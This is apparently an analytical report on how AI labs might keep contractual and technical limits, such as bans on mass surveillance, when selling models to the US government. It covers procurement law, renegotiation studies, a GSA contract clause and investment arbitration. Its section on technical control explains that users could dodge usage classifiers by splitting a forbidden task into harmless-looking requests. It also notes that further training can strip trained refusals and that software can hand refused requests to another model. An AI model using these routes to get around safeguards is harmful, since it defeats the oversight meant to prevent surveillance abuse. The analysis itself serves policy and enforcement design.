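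In 1967, Jamaica promised the US company Revere Copper that it would not impose new taxes for 25 years, but in 1974 it imposed a large levy on bauxite. Jamaica's Supreme Court held that the promise could not bind the legislature. After Revere had closed its plant, a majority of the arbitrators who heard its claim against its political risk insurer disagreed with the court and found that Jamaica had broken its commitment.

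A clause can also stay in the contract while the state gets much of what it wants. In 2009 Mongolia fixed the main taxes on the Oyu Tolgoi copper mine for 30 years, then pressed repeatedly for a better deal. In 2022 the mine's foreign owner wrote off $2.4 billion that a Mongolian state company owed it. Both sides agreed to the change, so neither was in breach.

An equilibrium clause is a poor fit for a red line because the lab doesn't want payment for the newly permitted surveillance. The nearest equivalent would be a right to withdraw if the government changes a listed rule. The lab could leave after a fixed handover period, with its costs paid and without being excluded from other work. The Pentagon might accept the handover period, since it says it fears a sudden withdrawal. It would be much less likely to give up its power to exclude the lab, and it isn't clear that an official could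 validly promise not to use a national security power.

### What a promise from the US government is worth

The US government can usually end a contract for its own convenience without breaching it. Standard procurement contracts include this right, and courts may read it into a contract that omits it, under a 1963 decision called *G.L. Christian & Associates v. United States*. The supplier can recover payment for work it has done and the reasonable costs of stopping, but not the profit it expected on the rest. Courts rarely interfere unless the government acted in bad faith or abused its discretion.

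The July 2025 agreements with the labs gave more room to negotiate. Anthropic described its award as a prototype "other transaction" agreement, a form Congress created so the Pentagon could buy new technology without most of the standard procurement rules. A lab can ask for a longer notice period or a larger termination payment in such an agreement. But the award's value of "up to" $200 million was a ceiling, and a customer that has promised to order very little can withdraw by ordering nothing more.

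Termination for convenience doesn't breach a red line, because it ends the lab's obligation to supply the government. It does affect bargaining, and a good termination payment can help the lab. In the earlier example, the lab spent 100 on an installation for which the state had agreed to pay 140. If the termination payment covers the full 100, the lab loses nothing by refusing to drop a red line. It would then give up only a red line that it values at less than the expected profit of 40, and it would have given that one up at the outset. If the payment covers only 60, because the lab paid for security clearances and a special model out of its own funds, the lab loses 40 by refusing. It would then give up any red line it values at less than 80. A lab that wants its limits to hold should therefore charge as much of its preparation as it can to the contract.

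The government might instead keep the contract and break the restriction. It has two special defenses, both based on the idea that its role as a contractor should not stop it from governing as a lawmaker.

The sovereign acts doctrine excuses a government's breach of contract if a "public and general" act caused it. In *Horowitz v. United States* (1925), a merchant bought silk from the Army, and a government embargo on shipping silk by rail delayed delivery until the price had fallen. The Supreme Court denied him damages because the embargo applied to everyone. The unmistakability doctrine prevents courts from finding that the government gave up a sovereign power in a contract unless the contract does so in unmistakable terms.

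*United States v. Winstar Corp.* (1996) narrowed both defenses. In the 1980s, federal regulators persuaded healthy savings banks to take over failing ones. In return, the banks could count an accounting asset, called supervisory goodwill, toward their required capital. Congress largely ended this treatment in 1989, which left several banks short of the requirements. The Supreme Court held, by seven votes to two, that the government had to pay for breaking its promise.

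Justice David Souter's lead opinion treated the promise as allocating risk, with the government agreeing to cover the loss if the law changed but not to leave the law alone. Ordering it to pay did not stop Congress from legislating, so the unmistakability doctrine did not apply. Souter also rejected the sovereign acts defense because the 1989 law was aimed in large part at the government's own bargains. Justice Antonin Scalia and two others reached the same result by finding that the unmistakability doctrine did apply but that the promise was clear enough to satisfy it. Since neither line of reasoning had a majority, a careful lawyer would draft to satisfy both.

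A lab could probably get past these defenses in the most likely dispute. If the Pentagon runs the forbidden search, it acts as a customer using a product, which is not a public or general act. If Congress passed a law requiring all federal AI contracts to allow every lawful use, *Winstar* would give labs with existing contracts a good claim for damages.

A company that sues the government for breach of contract can usually claim only damages. The Court of Federal Claims, which hears most large contract claims against the United States, generally cannot order the government to perform a contract or to stop breaching it, and neither can other federal courts. (Arbitration of contract claims follows different rules.) Damages can also take years to win. A trial court awarded Glendale Federal, one of the banks in *Winstar*, $909 million in 1999, but an appeals court threw out that award and in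 2004 upheld a smaller one of $381 million, 15 years after Congress had changed the law. A lab whose model had been used to search purchased data would have no comparable financial loss to prove.

The parties could agree in advance on a sum owed for each breach. US courts enforce such terms if the sum is a reasonable estimate of a loss that would be hard to measure, but not if it is a penalty. Harm to a lab's reputation is hard to measure, but a sum large enough to deter the Pentagon would probably look like a penalty.

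The right to stop work matters more than the right to sue. OpenAI says it could terminate its contract if the government violated it, "as with any contract". But standard procurement terms require a supplier to keep working during a dispute, and one that stops without sufficient cause can itself be in breach. OpenAI has not published its termination terms, which may be more favorable. A lab drafting its own contract should seek an express right to suspend the disputed use as soon as it has reasonable grounds to suspect a breach. The Pentagon would resist any version that let the lab cut off a whole system during an operation, so a suspension limited to the disputed use has a better chance of being accepted.

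### How often contracts are reopened

The law sets out what happens after a breach, but parties to long government contracts more often renegotiate. The best-known evidence comes from J. Luis Guasch's *Granting and Renegotiating Infrastructure Concessions* (2004), a World Bank study of about 1,000 concessions that governments in Latin America and the Caribbean awarded between 1985 and 2000. A concession lets a private company run a public service, such as a water system or a toll road, for a fixed period, often 20 or 30 years. Guasch counted a change as a renegotiation only if it was substantial and the contract had not already provided for it.

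| Sector | Share renegotiated | Average time to renegotiation |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 10% | 2.3 years |
| Transport | 55% | 3.1 years |
| Water and sanitation | 74% | 1.6 years |
| All concessions, including telecommunications | 30% | 2.2 years |

The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions within months of their July 2025 agreement, which is early even by these standards. In Guasch's study, however, companies requested 61% of the renegotiations, governments requested 26%, and both together requested the remaining 13%, so most were not sovereign hold-up. Many companies seem to have bid low to win the concession and then asked for better terms once the government could not easily replace them. About 62% of the renegotiations raised prices for users.

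Renegotiation rates varied with how governments chose the company, which fits this explanation. When governments awarded the concession to the bidder who offered users the lowest price, 60% of contracts were renegotiated, compared with 11% when they chose the bidder who offered to pay the government the most. Contracts awarded by competitive bidding were renegotiated in 46% of cases, compared with 8% for those negotiated directly. The lower rate for direct negotiation is a poor argument for avoiding competition, since a company that has negotiated generous terms in private has less need to reopen them.

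Other features of the design also mattered. Contracts that required specific investments were renegotiated 70% of the time, compared with 18% for contracts that set targets for results. The rate was 17% where a regulatory body already existed and 61% where none did. It was 17% where a law set out the regulatory framework, 28% where a decree did, and 40% where the framework existed only in the contract.

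These figures come from comparisons, not experiments. Electricity concessions had fewer renegotiations but may also have had better regulators, and countries that passed good laws probably differed from the rest in other ways. A toll is also easier to adjust than a ban on surveillance. Still, the figures suggest that a lab should be wary of relying on a restriction that exists only in its contract. They lend some support to defining the forbidden result, such as a profile of an American built from purchased data, instead of prescribing how the Pentagon must organize its work.

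Erik Woodhouse's *The Obsolescing Bargain Redux?* (2006) examined 34 private power projects in 13 developing countries, where the contracts had much stronger legal protection. Foreign investors typically built a plant and sold its electricity to a state utility under a decades-long contract, often priced in dollars, with government guarantees and arbitration abroad. When several currencies collapsed in the late 1990s, utilities that collected revenue in local money could no longer afford the power.

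Outcomes varied more than Vernon's theory would predict, and some projects kept their original terms. Woodhouse distinguished "risk engineering", meaning guarantees and other legal protections, from "strategic management", such as keeping prices close to those of other plants and finding capable local partners. He concluded that investors had relied too heavily on risk engineering. A contract that became very expensive for the host country was in danger however well the lawyers wrote it. India's Dabhol plant, which Enron developed, had a federal guarantee and a right to foreign arbitration. The state of Maharashtra still cancelled the project in 1995, renegotiated it in 1996 and stopped paying for its power in 2001.

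A restriction that blocks work the military badly wants to do is a lab's equivalent of a high power price. On this view, Anthropic's decision to drop most of its restrictions and defend two made sense, although the Pentagon would not accept even two. Woodhouse's advice has a limit here, because a lab that gives up its restriction on the one use it cares about keeps very little, whereas a power company that cuts its price by a tenth keeps most of its income.

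Renegotiation can also work in the company's favor. OpenAI reopened its own agreement within days of signing, and the March 2 wording restricted the Pentagon more than the original had. The Pentagon had just fallen out with its only supplier for classified work and needed a replacement, so OpenAI probably had more leverage that weekend than it would have later.

### The government's standard clause

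A government that buys from many suppliers can put its own terms into every contract instead of bargaining over each supplier's usage policy. The General Services Administration (GSA), the federal government's central purchasing agency, proposed to do this on March 6, 2026, a week after Hegseth announced Anthropic's designation. Agencies buy commercial products through GSA's long-term "schedule" contracts. These typically include the vendor's standard license terms, according to *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, but the proposed clause did not mention those terms.

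GSA's draft *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would have overridden any conflicting policy of the contractor or the model's provider. It gave the government an irrevocable license to use the system "for any lawful Government purpose" for the length of the contract. It also prohibited the system from refusing a request because of the vendor's "discretionary policies", but explicitly did not require anyone to retrain a model. Refusals trained into the model might therefore have survived, but those that depended on the lab's usage policy would not have.

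Under this clause, an agency could have run the search of purchased data regardless of the lab's usage policy. Selling through a reseller would not have exempted the lab, because the draft made the reseller responsible for the lab's compliance. However, the draft let an agency and a contractor agree to change the license terms for a particular order, so a lab might have restored a red line with one willing agency at a time.

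GSA published the draft through its routine process for updating schedule contracts, not as a formal regulation, as Sheppard Mullin's *GSA's New Proposed "American AI" Clause for Schedule Contracts* (2026) explains. Industry objected to the "any lawful" license and many other terms, including a ban on foreign AI components. In June GSA issued a revision that dropped that license and the rule against refusals. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) describes the new license as limited to the purposes of the particular contract or order and to the model's commercially available features.

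The revision also made the clause harder for labs to change. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) noted in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* that the parties could no longer adjust the clause for an individual order by mutual agreement. Any change now needed the contracting officer's written authorization.

GSA adopted a final version at the end of September, and it became mandatory for new contracts on October 19. Will (2026) reported in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that contracting officers may also choose to add it to existing contracts. The government may suspend use of a model "at any time", whereas the June draft had tied suspension to unresolved performance problems. The contractor has seven days to report a change that materially weakens a model's safety guardrails.

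*GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, also from Wiley, confirms that the final clause still takes precedence over conflicting vendor terms. That matters less without the "any lawful" license. If an agency orders a tool for summarizing documents, a lab's ban on surveillance probably doesn't conflict with the order. But the ban might conflict with an order that calls for analysis of purchased data, and the lab would do better to settle the question before accepting that order.

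Civil liberties groups were relieved but not fully satisfied. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Will (2026), in *'Hallelujah'*, that the clause leaves "a little bit of room" for an official to try to coerce a vendor. He was referring to the requirement that contractors make reasonable efforts to build models that prioritize "accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity", which an administration could interpret to suit its politics. He still thought the clause was better balanced than the first draft.

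GSA issued the clause as a "class deviation", a departure from its own regulations that lasts until the agency withdraws it or completes a formal rulemaking. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) reports that the rulemaking was still to come as of November 27. GSA could therefore restore the March language through another deviation, which would be faster than changing a formal rule. The clause also doesn't govern agreements the Pentagon negotiates itself, where Hegseth's instruction to include "any lawful use" still applies.

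Anthropic has continued to sell to civilian agencies through GSA. On October 27, eight days after the clause became mandatory, Wilkinson reported that agencies would get 40% off usage of Claude models under an expanded OneGov agreement (Wilkinson, 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*). The agreement has no minimum purchase, so an agency that dislikes Anthropic's terms can stop buying without terminating the agreement.

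## Keeping technical control of the deployed model

A red line in a contract deters a government only if the lab can find out when the government crosses it. The earlier condition for a state to keep its word, G ≤ dV/(1 − d), assumed that the company notices a breach at once. If the lab notices only with probability p, the condition becomes

G ≤ p × dV/(1 − d).

Suppose again that the forbidden use is worth 60 to the state (G), that the relationship is worth 10 a year (V), and that d is 0.9. The state then stands to lose 90, which is enough to deter it if the lab is sure to notice. If the lab has an even chance of noticing, the expected loss is 45 and the state does better by breaking the restriction. To deter the state, the chance of discovery has to be at least two in three.

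### What Anthropic could see

The US District Court for the Northern District of California described three layers of protection for the commercial version of Claude in its August ruling. Anthropic trains the model to behave in certain ways, runs safeguards that monitor for harmful activity and sometimes intervene, and requires users to agree to a usage policy.

Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, had much less of the middle layer. A monitoring tool gave prompts a risk score but could not block anything, and Anthropic had no access to the scores or the Pentagon's prompts. Anthropic's role in a deployment ended when it handed the model to the Pentagon or a main contractor. The court called the usage policy "a purely contractual limit". If Pentagon officials could read the scores, they could have policed their own users, but Anthropic would have depended on them to report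 their own department.

The training did survive the handover, since a model keeps refusing whatever it learned to refuse. But training is an imprecise way to enforce the two bans Anthropic cared about. A model usually can't tell from a table of phone locations whether a court approved the search, and it can't be sure from an image of a vehicle whether the vehicle is a live target or part of an exercise.

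A lab in this position learns about a breach from journalists, whistleblowers or contractors, if it learns at all. After an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about one military operation, Michael wrote that the episode "raised material doubts as to whether they would cause their software to stop working", according to Bot Mutiny. Asking contractors was one of the few ways Anthropic could learn how the Pentagon used its model, and the Pentagon held the question against it.

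### What OpenAI says it can check

OpenAI presented its February agreement as an improvement on those of other labs, which it said had reduced their technical guardrails and relied mainly on usage policies. It said its own arrangement would let it "independently verify" that nobody crossed its red lines. In an internal memo that later leaked, Amodei called the safety layer in OpenAI's deal "safety theater". The two companies are direct competitors, and neither company's description establishes what the arrangement can do.

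| | Claude Gov | OpenAI's arrangement, by its own account |
|---|---|---|
| Safety software | A monitor that records risk scores and cannot intervene | Software that OpenAI runs and updates, with "full discretion" over it |
| What the lab sees | Neither prompts nor scores | Enough to verify its red lines, though it has not published what it sees |
| The lab's staff | Respond to the Pentagon's feedback | Cleared engineers on site, with cleared safety researchers "in the loop" |
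| Stopping a use in progress | Impossible for the lab | Presumably possible, by blocking requests or ending the service |

OpenAI's model runs only in the cloud (in data centers, not on drones or other devices in the field). OpenAI argues that it therefore cannot power fully autonomous weapons. This is convincing for a drone that has to keep working after an enemy jams its radio, but less so for a weapon with a working data link, because a model in a data center could pick the target and send the weapon the coordinates. The model's location hardly matters for surveillance, since the records are probably in a data center already.

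OpenAI also runs classifiers, programs that scan requests and answers for signs of a forbidden use. Suppose a military sends a million requests a day and 50 of them break the rules. A classifier that catches 90% of the violations and wrongly flags one lawful request in a thousand would catch 45 violations and raise about 1,000 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in 20 would be real. If the classifier only alerts a reviewer, someone has to check about 1,045 alerts a day. If it blocks requests automatically, about 1,000 lawful requests fail each day, some of them possibly urgent.

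A user could also try to evade the classifier by splitting the work into harmless-looking steps. One request might match two lists of device numbers, and another might draw a map. The classifier would have to connect these requests, perhaps across different users, to detect a search for everyone who visited a mosque.

People are better at spotting violations because they can ask what a project is for. But the government grants security clearances and can withdraw them, and a clearance does not give its holder access to every secret program. An OpenAI engineer who saw a violation might be unable to describe it to executives who lacked the right clearance. Those executives would then have to decide whether to end a large contract without seeing the evidence.

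A contract term directing the lab to minimize refusals can weaken a red line without mentioning it. The drafts that The Intercept obtained included such a term, although both sides say the final contract does not. In the example, OpenAI could cut false alarms from 1,000 a day to 100 by making the classifier less sensitive, but it might then catch only 30 of the 50 violations. A lab that accepts a limit on refusals should ask for one that applies only to refusals of permitted work.

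### Leverage after the sale

Foreign investors faced a version of this problem long before AI. Companies with changing technology tended to keep their bargaining power after investing, as Kobrin found among manufacturers. Some companies that controlled access to customers also kept theirs.

When Iran nationalized the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company's fields in 1951, it got the wells and the refinery but not the tankers or the foreign buyers. The company threatened to sue anyone who bought the oil, and Iran's output fell from more than 600,000 barrels a day to a small fraction of that. The boycott worked because the other large oil companies joined it. Foreign companies returned to run the industry in 1954, but only after a coup backed by Britain and the United States, and Anglo-Iranian received only 40% of the new consortium. By the 1970s, exporting states could find independent customers, and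 many took over their oil industries for good.

A lab's equivalent of the tankers is either the running service or the next version of the model. A lab that runs the service can stop it immediately, but one that has handed over a copy, as Anthropic did, can only refuse to supply the next version. The customer then has months to look for another supplier before its copy falls far behind. In both cases, the lab has less leverage if a rival is willing to supply a model for the same use.

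### When control counts as a risk

Control over later versions of its model helps a lab keep its red line, but the D.C. Circuit upheld Anthropic's exclusion partly because of that control.

The court's reading of the law makes this worse for a lab with stronger controls. CCIA notes that the majority took "deny" to mean declining to grant or allow something. On that reading, a classifier that blocks a request denies a function. The definition the D.C. Circuit applied also covers extracting data, which a lab arguably does when it receives a log of classified prompts, even if only to check for violations.

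Judge Henderson objected in her dissent that a contractor would become a risk as soon as it was "willing and able to enforce" limits that the Pentagon thinks unreasonable. By its own account, OpenAI is more able to enforce limits than Anthropic was, but the Pentagon signed with it anyway. The law permits exclusion without requiring it, and OpenAI had accepted "all lawful purposes", so the Pentagon had less reason to expect OpenAI to block something it wanted. But if the two later disagree about a use, the government could cite the controls that OpenAI advertised in February as evidence against it. Unless the full court rehears the case, as Morse expects, any lab that builds real enforcement into a Pentagon system takes this risk.

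Judge Lin had been less worried about updates, since the Pentagon tests each new version before installing it. Anthropic cannot patch Claude like ordinary software, so any change requires testing a whole new model. Lin added that many defense suppliers could hide unwanted functions in an update. That is a good argument against singling out Anthropic, but it does less to reassure a commander, who might reply that the Pentagon should worry about those suppliers too.

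The government has serious reasons to want systems that no supplier can alter or withdraw. Soldiers rely on software behaving as it did in training. A supplier might go bankrupt or get new owners, and a hacker who gained access to the supplier's remote controls could use them against the military. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports a statement by acting attorney general Todd Blanche that the military needs full access to any model built into its sensitive systems, and that operational control belongs to the president and the Pentagon. The America First Policy Institute also argues that officials who answer to the public should make decisions about war.

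Hegseth's January memorandum demanded more than reliability requires. *When the court said Orwellian the Pentagon Anthropic ruling*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the memorandum as calling for models "free from usage policy constraints" and as treating moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". A usage policy can't make software fail in the middle of a battle, so the demand to remove usage constraints was about who sets the rules for using the models.

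US allies have a similar worry about American weapons. In March 2025, the Pentagon office that runs the F-35 program denied that the fighter had a kill switch. But foreign air forces that fly the F-35 still depend on the United States for software updates and spare parts, much the same dependence that troubled the D.C. Circuit.

A lab can design its controls to answer some of these objections. It could promise to keep each version in service for a fixed period, give the Pentagon a list of what the model is trained to refuse before every release, and block only the forbidden use without shutting down the system. It could also let a cleared inspector whom both sides trust hold the monitoring records, so that the lab never receives classified prompts. These measures address objections about surprise and secrecy, but they don't help if the government objects to the red line itself.

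### Models the state can replace

*Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) proposes that a military depend less on its suppliers by treating commercial models as interchangeable parts inside software that the state owns. A model would receive a task and return an analysis in a standard format. The state's software would choose the model, apply the restrictions, keep the logs and send the result to a person for approval. It would also control when to install a new version of a model or return to an old one.

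One suggested test for any military system is whether the mission can continue if one supplier changes its policy, withdraws its service or fails certification. The Pentagon's classified work would have failed this test in February 2026.

The proposal is conceptual, and Wei and Shu keep its internal methods secret, so how well it would work is hard to judge. A standard format would make it easier to switch to another model, but two models can answer the same prompt differently, so a military would still have to test each model on the tasks it needs done. Keeping a second model tested and ready also takes money and staff.

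This design would take away most of the control OpenAI says it has. The state would hold the logs and decide what counts as a valid refusal. If one lab's model refused a request, the software could pass the request to another lab's model within seconds. The forbidden use could then go ahead without the first lab's model.

A lab might still prefer to sell into such a system. A refusal that delays the military by only a few seconds poses little danger to an operation, which weakens the case for excluding the lab. This may be acceptable to a lab that mainly wants to avoid taking part in mass surveillance, but it does very little for one that wants to prevent it.

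Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, recommends that governments use open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. A government that holds the weights doesn't depend on the vendor's policies, finances or cleared staff. Grogan also argues that open models have caught up with the best commercial ones, but the best open models are still some months behind. Most of the leading open models also come from China, as Grogan acknowledges, and the Pentagon is unlikely to consider that a safer supply chain.

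A government could instead buy a private copy of a closed model's weights, with the right to retrain it. A small amount of further training can often remove trained refusals, so a lab selling on these terms should assume that the model's refusals will last only as long as the customer wants them. The lab would keep only its contract and its control over the next version.

### Signs that control has been lost

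A lab can lose control of a deployment while the contract stays exactly the same. Several changes should worry it:

- The customer moves the model from the lab's servers to its own hardware, or to devices in the field.
- Monitoring records stop reaching the lab, or reach it only after the customer has edited them.
- The lab needs the customer's approval to update a classifier, or the customer can switch the classifier off.
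- A performance target penalizes refusals without distinguishing forbidden requests from permitted ones.
- The customer or a contractor gains the right to retrain the model.
- The lab's cleared staff still fix bugs but no longer see what the projects are for.
- Refusals fall sharply although the work has not changed. Users may have learned to rephrase their requests, or the system may be sending the difficult ones to another model.

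A drop in refusals is easy to mistake for good news, because it could also mean that the classifier has become more accurate. With the customer's agreement, the lab can check by sending test requests that it knows break the rules and counting how many get through. It should also ask its staff to block one harmless test use in the live system. If they have to ask the customer to do it, the lab is relying on its contract rather than technical control.

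## International arbitration and investment treaties

A company in a dispute with a government would usually prefer not to have that government's courts decide it. Foreign companies can often avoid this through investor-state arbitration, in which a tribunal outside the state's courts hears an investor's claim against the state. Most claims rely on investment treaties, in which states promise each other's investors certain standards of treatment. *Update on investor–State arbitrations* (2026), from the UN's trade and development agency (UNCTAD), counts 1,463 known treaty claims by the end of 2025, at least 56 of them from that year.

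### How a claim works

Suppose a US lab builds a data center in South Korea and signs a five-year contract with a ministry there. The contract forbids mass surveillance, but two years later a new government tells the lab to drop the ban. The lab refuses, and the government revokes the data center's license.

The lab first needs the state's consent to arbitrate. South Korea's trade agreement with the United States already gives this consent to US investors in general. A state can also consent in a particular contract or in a national investment law. UNCTAD's *Investment Policy Monitor* (2025) found at least 99 known cases that invoked such laws.

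The lab must also have an investment in South Korea. Tribunals commonly look for a contribution of money or assets, some duration and some risk. Lightfoot, Nascimbene and Kryvoi expect data centers abroad to qualify under most treaties (*Technology-Based Disputes and Investment Treaty Arbitration*, 2026). A lab that only sells access to its model over the internet, from servers at home, might count as a trader rather than an investor. The Canadian drug maker Apotex lost a claim against the United States in 2013 for a similar reason. It made its products in Canada and exported them.

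Under the US–Korea agreement, the lab must give notice at least 90 days before it files a claim. Each side then appoints one arbitrator, and the two sides try to agree on a third. Many cases go to the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), which is part of the World Bank Group. Arbitration is slow. Huawei filed a claim in January 2022 over its exclusion from Sweden's 5G network, and the case was still pending in 2026.

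The tribunal then decides whether the state broke a promise in the treaty. The lab might claim expropriation, which includes outright seizure and measures that remove most of an investment's value. Revoking the data center's license might qualify, but cancelling one contract of many probably would not.

The lab might also claim a breach of "fair and equitable treatment". This standard covers arbitrary conduct, unfair procedure and, under many treaties, breaking specific assurances that the investor relied on. According to Lightfoot and colleagues, almost 95% of investment treaties include it in some form. The US–Korea agreement limits it to the minimum treatment that customary international law requires.

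Some treaties also contain an umbrella clause, in which the state promises to observe its obligations toward an investor. Such a clause can turn a breach of contract into a breach of the treaty, which would help a lab with a red line in its contract. But tribunals disagree about how far these clauses reach. The Swiss inspection company SGS brought similar claims against Pakistan and the Philippines. In 2003, the Pakistan tribunal held that the clause did not cover ordinary contract claims. In 2004, the Philippines tribunal read its clause more broadly but told SGS to have the courts named in the contract determine what it was owed.

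If the lab wins, the tribunal will almost certainly award it money. Tribunals can rarely order anything else, such as the repeal of a law, as Strain, Lie and colleagues (2024) note in *Compliance politics and international investment disputes*. South Korea could ask a special committee to annul an ICSID award, though only on narrow grounds. If the award stands, every ICSID member state must treat the sum as if its own courts had ordered it. Another treaty, the New York Convention, makes most non-ICSID awards enforceable abroad.

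A state that still refuses to pay may lose property in other countries. Embassies and military equipment are immune, so the investor has to find commercial assets. After Indonesia halted a geothermal power project in the late 1990s, the developer, Karaha Bodas, won $261 million from the state oil company under its contracts. It eventually collected the money from the oil company's bank accounts in New York.

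### How often states pay

Strain and colleagues examined 1,271 known treaty disputes up to the end of 2020. Tribunals had decided 595 of them and investors had won 44%, which left 260 awards against states. Sixteen researchers then searched public records for what happened next. After excluding 24 cases in which the tribunal had awarded no money or had not finished, they found:

| Outcome by the end of 2022 | Awards | Share |
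|---|---|---|
| The investor received all or part of the money | 101 | 43% |
| A court or committee annulled the award | 17 | 7% |
| The state clearly refused to pay | 10 | 4% |
| Unknown | 108 | 46% |

Whether states paid is unknown for about half of the 219 awards that remained in force, so it is hard to say how reliably they pay. States paid at least something on 46% of the 219 if none of the unknown cases led to payment, and on 95% if all of them did.

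ICSID's own study of 253 awards reached a more optimistic conclusion, that states generally comply voluntarily, according to Pinsent Masons' *ICSID study shows widescale investment treaty compliance despite growing scepticism*. ICSID has an interest in that conclusion. It counted only its own awards, which are the easiest to enforce, and it counted settlements as satisfying an award. City AM's *Governments owe $80bn in investor-state Arbitration losses* reported that the total known value of unpaid awards rose 31% between 2022 and 2024, to more than $83 billion.

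Settlements can differ greatly from what the tribunal ordered. In 2018 a tribunal ordered Egypt to pay the gas company Unión Fenosa $2.01 billion after Egypt stopped supplying gas to the company's export plant. The company went to courts in five jurisdictions to collect. In 2021 the parties completed a settlement that restarted the plant and reorganized its ownership, with no direct payment from Egypt. Pakistan similarly settled an $845 million award to the Turkish company Karkey by releasing the company's ships and ending other lawsuits.

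A lab could use an award in the same way, by offering to give up the money if the state restores the restriction. But it would first need to win a large award, which is unlikely for a forbidden use alone.

### Whether treaties change what states do

A lab would benefit more if the prospect of an award deterred the state from breaking its promise. Most of the decline in outright expropriation came too early for treaties to explain it. Michael Minor's *The Demise of Expropriation as an Instrument of LDC Policy* (1994) counts 83 acts in the peak year, 1975, and only a handful a year by the early 1980s. States had signed fewer than 400 bilateral investment treaties by the end of the 1980s and more than 1,800 by the end of the 1990s. Treaties also did not stop Venezuela from taking over foreign oil and mining projects in the 2000s. One of the owners, Gold Reserve, won an award in 2014 and later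 received more than $250 million, but by 2022 Venezuela was still $930 million behind on the settlement.

A treaty might still deter less visible measures, such as punitive taxes, but these are harder to count. Researchers have more often tested whether treaties attract investment, on the theory that companies will invest more if they feel safer. Neumayer and Spess's *Do Bilateral Investment Treaties Increase Foreign Direct Investment to Developing Countries?* (2005) compared 119 countries between 1970 and 2001 and found that those with more treaties attracted considerably more investment. But countries often sign treaties while they are opening up to foreign business in other ways. Emma Aisbett's *Bilateral Investment Treaties and Foreign Direct Investment* (2009) found no reliable effect after accounting for this. Brada, Drabek and Iwasaki's *Does Investor Protection Increase Foreign Direct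 Investment?* (2021) pooled 2,107 estimates from 74 studies and concluded that the average effect was close to zero.

Some evidence suggests that breaching an investment treaty deters investors. Todd Allee and Clint Peinhardt's *Contingent Credibility* (2011) found that treaties brought in more investment only if the country stayed out of ICSID disputes. Investment fell in countries that faced a claim, and it fell further in those that lost the case. However, a financial crisis can both provoke claims and frighten investors, so the claims may not have caused the whole decline.

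### Argentina after 2001

Argentina's economic crisis is the best-known example of one that provoked claims. In the 1990s the government sold its utilities to private companies, many of them foreign, and let them calculate their prices in dollars. After the economy collapsed in 2001, the government converted those prices to pesos and froze them while the peso lost most of its value. Foreign investors responded with more than 40 treaty claims.

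Two US investors in gas companies, CMS and LG&E, sued Argentina over nearly the same measures under the same treaty, which exempted measures necessary to protect "essential security interests". In 2005, CMS's tribunal rejected Argentina's plea of emergency and awarded the company $133 million. A year later, LG&E's tribunal accepted the plea for about 17 months of the country's economic crisis. It awarded LG&E $57 million for losses outside that period.

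Argentina then refused for years to pay, arguing that investors had to collect through its own courts. In 2012 the United States withdrew trade preferences because Argentina had not paid two US companies. In 2013 Argentina settled five awards at a discount of about a quarter and paid in bonds. Law360's *Argentina Seeks Pause In $732M Arbitral Award Suit* reported in October 2026 that the US utility AES was still trying to enforce an award in a Washington court.

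Some of the investors eventually received payment, but the tribunals did not restore dollar prices. The US government's help also mattered, and a US lab in a dispute with Washington would not have it.

### Has arbitration ended the obsolescing bargain?

In *Obsolescence of the Obsolescing Bargain* (2021), Karl Sauvant and Louis Wells argue that arbitration has largely overturned Vernon's thesis. In their view, a company is no longer exposed once it has sunk its investment, because it can enforce the original contract through international arbitration. A government that signs a bad contract may therefore have to keep it or pay heavily to get out of it.

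Under the earlier condition, a state keeps its word if a breach would lose it at least as much as it would gain. Arbitration adds the expected cost of an award to the loss of future business. Suppose the state would gain 60 from a breach and, because a rival supplier is available, would lose only 18 in future business. It would break its promise unless it also expected to pay the investor at least 42.

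The argument fits Karaha Bodas better than it fits Argentina, where the state changed the terms anyway and paid late. Another possible reason fewer bargains obsolesced is that governments wanted more foreign investment, and so had less reason to quarrel with the investors they had, whether or not those investors could sue. Wint and Grosse (2005), in *Has the obsolescing bargain obsolesced?*, cite UNCTAD's finding that 95% of changes to countries' investment policies between 1991 and 2002 made them more welcoming to investors.

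Critics object that enforceable contracts also make bad terms hard to change. Officials may sign a contract when they know much less than the company, or because they were bribed, and later governments are still bound by it. Sauvant and Wells share this concern and conclude that governments need to get their contracts right at the start.

This objection also applies to AI. If a tribunal could make the Pentagon pay heavily for changing the restrictive contracts that Michael inherited, a company and a few officials could bind later elected governments on military questions that neither understood well at the time. A supporter of the red line could answer that a promise that lapses with each new administration isn't worth much. A fixed date for reviewing the terms would partly answer the objection, but it would also give the government an opportunity to demand that the red line be removed.

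### Why a US lab can't use a treaty against Washington

Investment treaties protect foreign investors, so a US company has no treaty claim against the United States. It might try to acquire a foreign parent, but whether that helps depends on when it does so.

Philip Morris tried something similar in Australia. The Australian government announced on April 29, 2010 that it would require plain packaging for cigarettes (Dorsey & Whitney's *Philip Morris Asia Ltd (HK) v Commonwealth of Australia* (2016) gives the chronology). The next year, the group moved its Australian business under a Hong Kong company, Philip Morris Asia, which then sued under Hong Kong's treaty with Australia. The tribunal refused to hear the claim in the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Award on Jurisdiction and Admissibility* (2015). It found that the group had reorganized when the dispute was already foreseeable, mainly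 to gain the treaty's protection. The tribunal added that restructuring to get treaty protection "is not per se illegitimate" (quoted by IISD, a research institute).

By the time of Hegseth's January 2026 memorandum, and perhaps by the Pentagon's first demand the previous fall, it would have been too late for Anthropic to gain treaty protection by restructuring under a foreign company. Restructuring earlier might not have helped either. US treaties usually let the government deny protection to a foreign company that Americans own or control if it does no substantial business in the country where it is incorporated. A US lab would need a real foreign owner or a real foreign headquarters rather than a shell company.

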